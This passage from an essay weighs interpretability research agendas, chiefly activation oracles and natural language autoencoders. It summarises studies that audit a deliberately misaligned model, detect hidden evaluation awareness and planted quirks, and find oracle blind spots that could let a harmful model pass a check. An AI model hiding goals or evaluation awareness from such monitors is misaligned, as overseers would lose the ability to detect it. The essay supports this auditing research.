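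*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) challenges the second question. It argues that interpretability has overhead that methods working only from a model's text don't, so if both have to win on the same score, the work that survives may not be the work that produces understanding. This is a fair concern about agendas that aim to explain. Such an agenda can instead offer a prediction that follows from its explanation and that others would not have made. If it can offer neither a better score nor such a prediction, an outsider can't distinguish it from one that only produces good stories.

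### Explaining activations in plain language

One agenda that grew quickly in 2026 involves training language models to describe another model's internal states in ordinary English. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. It receives an internal state and a question, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested, and answers the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a related method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). One language model turns the internal state into a written description, and a second model tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so the NLA works somewhat like an SAE with text in place of latents.

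The agenda has nearly every advantage that helped dictionary learning grow, and it is even easier to explain because the output looks like a readable thought. Neuronpedia hosts NLAs that visitors can try, and Anthropic released its training code and trained NLAs for popular open models. MATS fellows work on oracles with Nanda. By May, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) was calling the work "rapidly developing", and papers soon used oracles as a ready-made tool. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) subtracted the internal states of an ordinary model from those of a model with a planted quirk and asked an oracle to describe the difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to ask whether a model believed it was in an evaluation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that two groups invented NLAs independently.

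A useless version of the method would probably have grown too with this much help, so the growth should barely change an outsider's opinion of it. The answers to the four questions are more informative.

Researchers have already run several tests that NLAs could have failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with an NLA outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This matters because access to the training data was enough for one team to succeed in the earlier auditing game. These results are a much better start than SAEs had.

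In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) trained secret words into models that never said them, then asked four oracles to recover the words. Because the correct words were known, they could compare five ways of estimating how confident an oracle should be. The best method had the oracle score a list of possible answers. This result is useful, but an auditor who can list the possible answers has much less reason to prefer an oracle to a probe.

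The baselines are harder to get right. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) warn of "text inversion", in which an oracle can recover the words the model was reading and answer from those, doing no better than somebody who reads the transcript. They also found that current oracles are vague and make things up. Their four changes to the training improved the oracles' ability only marginally but made them considerably more pleasant to use. They also released AObench, a set of standard tests that should make later claims easier to compare.

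NLAs have a similar problem. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that their explanations include verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training doesn't make these claims less frequent. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* calls the original version's output mostly made up, though its writer was proposing a replacement. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves, but SAE research in 2024 is a reason to want more evidence than a rising reconstruction score.

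Outsiders have run some of these tests, but Anthropic ran the most important one, the investigation of the misaligned model. An independent group repeating it with strong baselines would be more informative than another dozen papers that use oracles as a tool. Such a group should check whether the oracle has blind spots, an issue that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) identifies. A model's state may contain a concept that the oracle fails to put into words, so a model could be harmful even if the oracle reports no problem.

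The last question has the most encouraging answer. Kantamneni led the largest comparison of SAEs with probes before helping to lead the NLA work, and Marks, another NLA author, had argued about what such comparisons show. Adam Karvonen helped build the main SAE benchmark before working on the original oracles. These people have changed methods before and could do it again. The answer is less clear for a new fellow whose only paper is about an oracle.

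On this evidence, the agenda deserves more confidence than dictionary learning did in early 2024. Outsiders should base that confidence on the auditing result and lower it if nobody else can reproduce the result.

### When an agenda shrinks

Agendas can also lose people for reasons unrelated to results. An advocate may change jobs, a funder may change its priorities, or a newer topic may have more unclaimed projects. Suppose an outsider thinks a method has a 30% chance of being useful, and a famous supporter then leaves the agenda. If 60% of agendas with useful methods would shrink after such a departure, compared with 70% of those with useless methods, then seeing the agenda shrink should lower the outsider's estimate only to about 27%.

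The questions about growth also apply when an agenda shrinks. When DeepMind moved away from basic SAE research in March 2025, it reported a test that SAEs had failed and listed other reasons, so its decision was informative. A student who dropped SAEs a few months later because everyone seemed to be leaving added no evidence, just as laboratory C added none by adopting the method. People who found SAEs useful kept working on them. In its June 2026 updates, Anthropic called them a valuable tool and presented a fellowship project on a new variant.

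MATS is an even clearer case. It cut interpretability's share of its places for the sake of balance, and anyone who took the cut as a judgment on SAEs would have misread it.
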